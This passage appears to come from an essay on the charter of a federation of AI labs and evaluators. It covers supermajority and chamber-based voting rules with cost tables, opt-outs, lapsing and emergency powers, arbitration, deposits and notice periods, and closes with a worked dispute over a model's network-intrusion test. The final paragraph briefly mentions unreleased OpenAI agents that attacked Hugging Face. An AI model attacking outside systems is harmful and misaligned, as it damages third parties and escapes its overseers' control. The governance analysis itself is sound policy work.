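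*The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter, explains the steep rise. Under majority rule, if one member demands too much, the others can seek someone else's vote, but when everyone must agree, each member can hold out for most of the benefit. Some American towns let the owners of 20% of the nearby property block a zoning change. A developer there needs the consent of the other 80%, which is much easier to get than everyone's.

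Suppose that reaching agreement in a federation of nine places a burden of 4 units on each member if a rule requires five votes, and that this burden doubles with each extra vote required. Suppose also that every proposal gets exactly the votes it needs, and that all members are equally likely to be on the losing side. Under a five-vote rule, each member can expect to lose four times in nine. If each loss is a burden of 90 units, the expected burden from losing is 40 units per proposal, and the total is 44.

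| Votes needed | Cost of reaching agreement | Total if losing costs 27 | Total if losing costs 90 | Total if losing costs 360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | **16** | 44 | 164 |
| 6 | 8 | 17 | 38 | 128 |
| 7 | 16 | 22 | **36** | 96 |
| 8 | 32 | 35 | 42 | 72 |
| 9 | 64 | 64 | 64 | **64** |

The best rule therefore depends on the subject. Five of nine votes might be enough to set the format of incident reports, and seven to pass the budget. A rule that could force a lab to hand over its model's weights might need all nine. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to insist on near-unanimity before a group can take their property, and sometimes to prefer leaving the matter to private choice. A charter can leave a matter to its members by not giving the centre power over it.

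The weak point is the assumption that every member is equally likely to lose a vote. In a federation of five labs and four evaluators, the evaluators know that the labs outnumber them. If losing costs 90 and the labs always vote together, a five-vote rule costs an evaluator 94 and a lab only 4. The labs would choose that rule, but the evaluators would prefer to require eight votes, which lowers each evaluator's expected cost to 54.5 if the labs pick their three evaluator allies at random.

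### Voting with five labs and four evaluators

| Rule | Evaluators needed if all labs agree | Labs needed if all evaluators agree | Who can block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five votes | None | One | Any five members |
| Six votes | One | Two | Any four members |
| Seven votes | Two | Three | Any three members |
| Eight votes | Three | Four | Any two members |
| Nine votes | Four | Five | Any one member |
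| A majority of each group | Three | Three | Two evaluators or three labs |

If a proposal needs five votes, the five labs can pass it alone, so they could weaken a testing standard even if every evaluator objected. If it needs six, the labs need one evaluator's vote, which they could win by promising early access to their next models. The four evaluators can block a proposal at this threshold if they vote together, but so can any four labs. If all nine votes are needed, a single lab can block any proposal or demand a favour for its vote.

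A separate majority in each group means that three of the five labs and three of the four evaluators must agree. That is still six votes, but five labs and one friendly evaluator are no longer enough. The drawback is that two evaluators can block a decision, because a two–two split isn't a majority. If the labs found that unacceptable, the charter could require only half of the evaluators to agree, so that blocking would take three.

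Nine members can vote yes or no in 512 different combinations. A proposal passes in 130 of them under the six-vote rule, 80 with separate majorities and 46 under the seven-vote rule. Separate majorities thus cause less deadlock than a seven-vote rule, and yet the labs need three evaluators instead of two. (Real votes aren't random, so these counts are only a rough guide.)

Buchanan and Tullock make the same argument about parliaments in *The Bicameral Legislature*. They imagine nine people divided equally among labour, property and trade. Each interest elects one member of the first chamber, while each member of the second represents one person from every interest. Labour and property can outvote trade in the first chamber, but may need some of trade's voters in the second. Two chambers can protect minorities more easily than a larger majority in one chamber, but only if the chambers represent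 people in significantly different ways. If both chambers consisted of labs, the second would delay decisions without giving minorities more protection.

Experiments give some support to a related theory, that decisions are more stable when two chambers must agree. *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability* describes experiments that kept the number of participants and their preferences the same and changed only how they were divided between chambers. The results largely fitted the theory. Stable rules help labs plan their testing, but stability also makes a bad rule harder to repeal.

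The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies timber, has run a system like this with economic, social and environmental chambers. FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* requires two-thirds of all votes cast and a simple majority in each chamber. In the nine-member federation, the two-thirds requirement would add nothing because three labs and three evaluators are two-thirds of the members.

Members of such a system have good reason to fight over who belongs in which chamber. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* lists 2025 motions on how to assign new members to chambers and on adding a fourth, Indigenous chamber. In an AI federation, labs might try to get consulting firms that depend on them for business admitted to the evaluators' group. If three such firms joined the four existing evaluators, a majority would be four votes, and the labs would need only one vote from the original evaluators. The existing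 evaluators should therefore have to approve any addition to their group, and applicants should be able to appeal unfair rejections.

### How to limit the centre

Voting rules protect members when the centre makes a rule, but members also need protection once the rule is in force. A minimum standard gives them some, but labs can abuse it by advertising a bare pass as proof that a model is safe.

#### Opt-outs with published reasons

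An opt-out lets a member refuse a rule that suits it badly without leaving the federation. Britain's Corporate Governance Code lets listed companies depart from a provision if they explain why. In *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council, which is responsible for the code, asks companies to give the background, a convincing reason, the risks and how they will reduce them, and, if they expect to comply later, a date.

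Companies can abuse this freedom by giving reasons that explain nothing, such as wanting to keep a chairman's skills and experience. The regulator also found several companies that reported full compliance when they had clearly departed from the code. But a review of 100 companies by the FRC (2025) found that explanations were getting clearer, so the system can improve when somebody reads them.

Under the International Health Regulations, a government whose border measures seriously disrupt travel must justify them to the World Health Organization within 48 hours, according to a fact sheet by the nonprofit VERTIC, which the WHO (2020) hosts. The WHO can ask the government to reconsider but can't make it. When the WHO declared covid-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions. According to *The adoption of international travel measures*, 60% of its members had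 already adopted travel measures. Many of these were only health checks, which the WHO didn't object to in the same way. But *How Did Human Rights Fare in Amendments to the International Health Regulations?* criticises governments for continuing to impose travel bans without offering any public health justification.

An AI charter could avoid some of this by making an opt-out valid only once the member has published its reasons. It shouldn't allow opt-outs from incident reporting, because the labs most likely to use them would be those with something to hide.

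The WHO can also change its rules without collecting nearly 200 signatures, because amendments bind every government that doesn't reject them by a deadline. The WHO (2024) warned governments that a late rejection would have no effect. This method would suit technical updates to AI tests, which go out of date quickly. But a centre could misuse it by sending out an unpopular change when members were busy with a big release.

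#### Powers that lapse

Members may be more willing to give the centre a power that expires unless they renew it. The WHO's temporary recommendations, for instance, expire after three months unless renewed, as ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains.

The number of votes needed for renewal matters a great deal, because a unanimity rule lets one member demand concessions. The European Union's sanctions on Russian individuals and companies have needed the consent of all 27 governments every six months. In March 2025 Hungary withheld its consent until less than 48 hours before more than 2,400 listings were due to expire. Liboreiro (2025) reports in *Hungary drops veto and agrees to prolong EU sanctions on Russian individuals* that the compromise took four living people off the list, three of whom Hungary had wanted removed. A year later, according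 to Verfassungsblog (2026), Hungary made its agreement to new sanctions and a €90 billion loan to Ukraine conditional on Russian oil flowing through a pipeline again.

This is the hold-out problem that Buchanan and Tullock described. After Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, lost an election in 2026, the EU considered renewing sanctions once a year instead of twice, according to UNITED24 Media's *EU Weighs One-Year Russia Sanctions Renewal Cycle as Orbán Era Ends*. That would halve the opportunities to hold out but keep the veto. An AI federation would do better to let a majority of each group renew a power. It should also count absent members as abstaining, or the labs could end a power by staying away from the meeting.

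#### Emergency powers with later review

In December 2025 EU governments bypassed one of these vetoes by using an emergency clause, which needs only a qualified majority, to keep the Russian central bank's assets frozen without a vote every six months. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that this broke the EU's treaties, because the freeze was in effect permanent and mainly a matter of foreign policy. SIEPS, a Swedish institute that studies the EU, warns that governments that strongly opposed the move may block later decisions that need unanimity.

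Any centre with an emergency power will be tempted to use it for things that are merely urgent or inconvenient. A charter can reduce the temptation by defining what triggers the power, setting an end date that the centre can't extend, and having outsiders review each use. The reviewers could include someone the affected member chooses. The WHO's emergency committees, for example, include an expert nominated by the affected country, which gives the country a say but no veto (WHO, 2023).

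Reviewers can also be too slow. On 22 and 23 January 2020 the WHO's committee was divided on covid-19 and thought it too early to declare an emergency, partly because its only choices were to declare one or do nothing. It changed its advice a week later. An AI centre should therefore have milder options than stopping a release, such as restricting a model to customers the lab has vetted.

#### Arbitration, deposits and notice

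If a lab and the centre disagree about whether the lab broke the rules, neither should decide. Each could name one arbitrator, and the third could be drawn at random from a list that both sides approved before the dispute. Arbitrators who hope for more work may still favour labs that have many cases. A lab could also delay the panel for weeks with procedural objections, so the charter needs a deadline and a default result if the panel misses it. If the default lifted a hold on the lab's release, the lab would gain by stalling. Keeping the hold seems better, since the lab has most of the evidence and can speed up the case by sharing it.

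With a deposit, the centre doesn't have to collect a fine from a lab that has left. Suppose a lab would gain $50 million by breaking a rule and has a 50% chance of being caught. The breach is a bad bet only if the lab stands to lose more than $100 million. A deposit that large would bankrupt most evaluators, so they would need smaller ones in proportion to their budgets. Whoever receives a forfeited deposit has a reason to make false accusations, so the money should go outside the federation. A very rich lab might treat its deposit as the price of releasing a model early, so the charter should require it to pay a new deposit afterwards.

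A notice period stops a lab from resigning the day before a bad report. With six months' notice, the lab would stay bound for any model it released in that time, and investigations would continue to the end. North Korea weakened such a rule in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended it one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, and claimed in January 2003 that it had only that one day left to wait. A charter should make a suspended notice void. The centre could also misuse the period by passing rules aimed at the departing lab, so only the rules in force when the lab gave notice should bind it.

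### A disputed finding, day by day

Suppose an American lab plans to release a model in three weeks. Under the charter, a model counts as dangerous if it breaks into a standard simulated company network in at least 10% of attempts, using tools that a skilled attacker could get. An evaluator reports that the model succeeded in six of 20 attempts. The lab got only one success in 20 when it ran the test, and it objects that the evaluator's tools were unrealistic.

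So few attempts can't settle whether one set-up is better than the other. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide seven successes at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. The charter therefore provides for a hold while somebody else repeats the test.

| Day | Who decides or acts? | What happens? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator | It reports to the lab and the centre at the same time |
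| 1 | The centre | It checks that the evidence is complete, orders a hold of up to 14 days and warns other members without describing the technique |
| 3 | The lab | It files its objection and its own results |
| 4 | The outside panel | It rules on which tools are realistic and asks a British evaluator for 100 new attempts |
| 6 | The US government | It forbids the lab to share the model abroad |
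| 7 | The panel | It moves the test to an American evaluator, using tasks the British one has written |
| 12 | The American evaluator | It reports 24 successes in 100 attempts |
| 14 | The panel | It extends the hold for up to 60 days, or until the lab shows that it has fixed the problem |
| 21 | The first evaluator | It publishes its conclusion, without details that would help an attacker |

With 100 attempts, the true rate is probably between 17% and 33%, so the panel can be fairly confident that the model is over the limit. If the result had been four in 100, the panel would have lifted the hold on day 14, a week before the planned release, and the false alarm would have done the lab very little harm. Early access therefore benefits the lab as well, because the same mistake would have delayed it by about two weeks if the evaluator had got access only the day before release.

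The government's order is harder to deal with, as Britain's institute found in September. No charter can require a lab to break the law, so a lab that obeys the order keeps its deposit. The lab must still treat the order like an opt-out and publish as much of the reason as the law allows. The American evaluator solves the problem only if the US government accepts that evaluator and lets it report the result. If the government forbids every outside test, the panel has only the first evaluator's report and whatever records the lab can show it.

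The charter then has to specify what happens when the 60 days run out. If the hold lapses, a lab could benefit from a ban that prevents anyone from confirming the danger, and might lobby for one. If the hold lasts as long as the ban, a government could use the ban to keep a company it dislikes off the market indefinitely. Letting the panel renew the hold every 60 days, with published reasons, is probably the least bad option, but the panel could still lack the evidence it needs.

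The lab might also release the model anyway. It would forfeit its deposit, and three of the other four labs and three evaluators could vote to expel it, but the model would already be released. Because a panel decides on the hold, competitors don't vote on whether a rival may sell its product. This reduces the antitrust risk, but some remains because the labs agreed to the system.

A hold on release also doesn't restrict the lab's own use of the model. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face hadn't been released. The panel could order the lab to keep the model disconnected from outside networks during the hold, but someone would have to be inside the lab to check that it complied.
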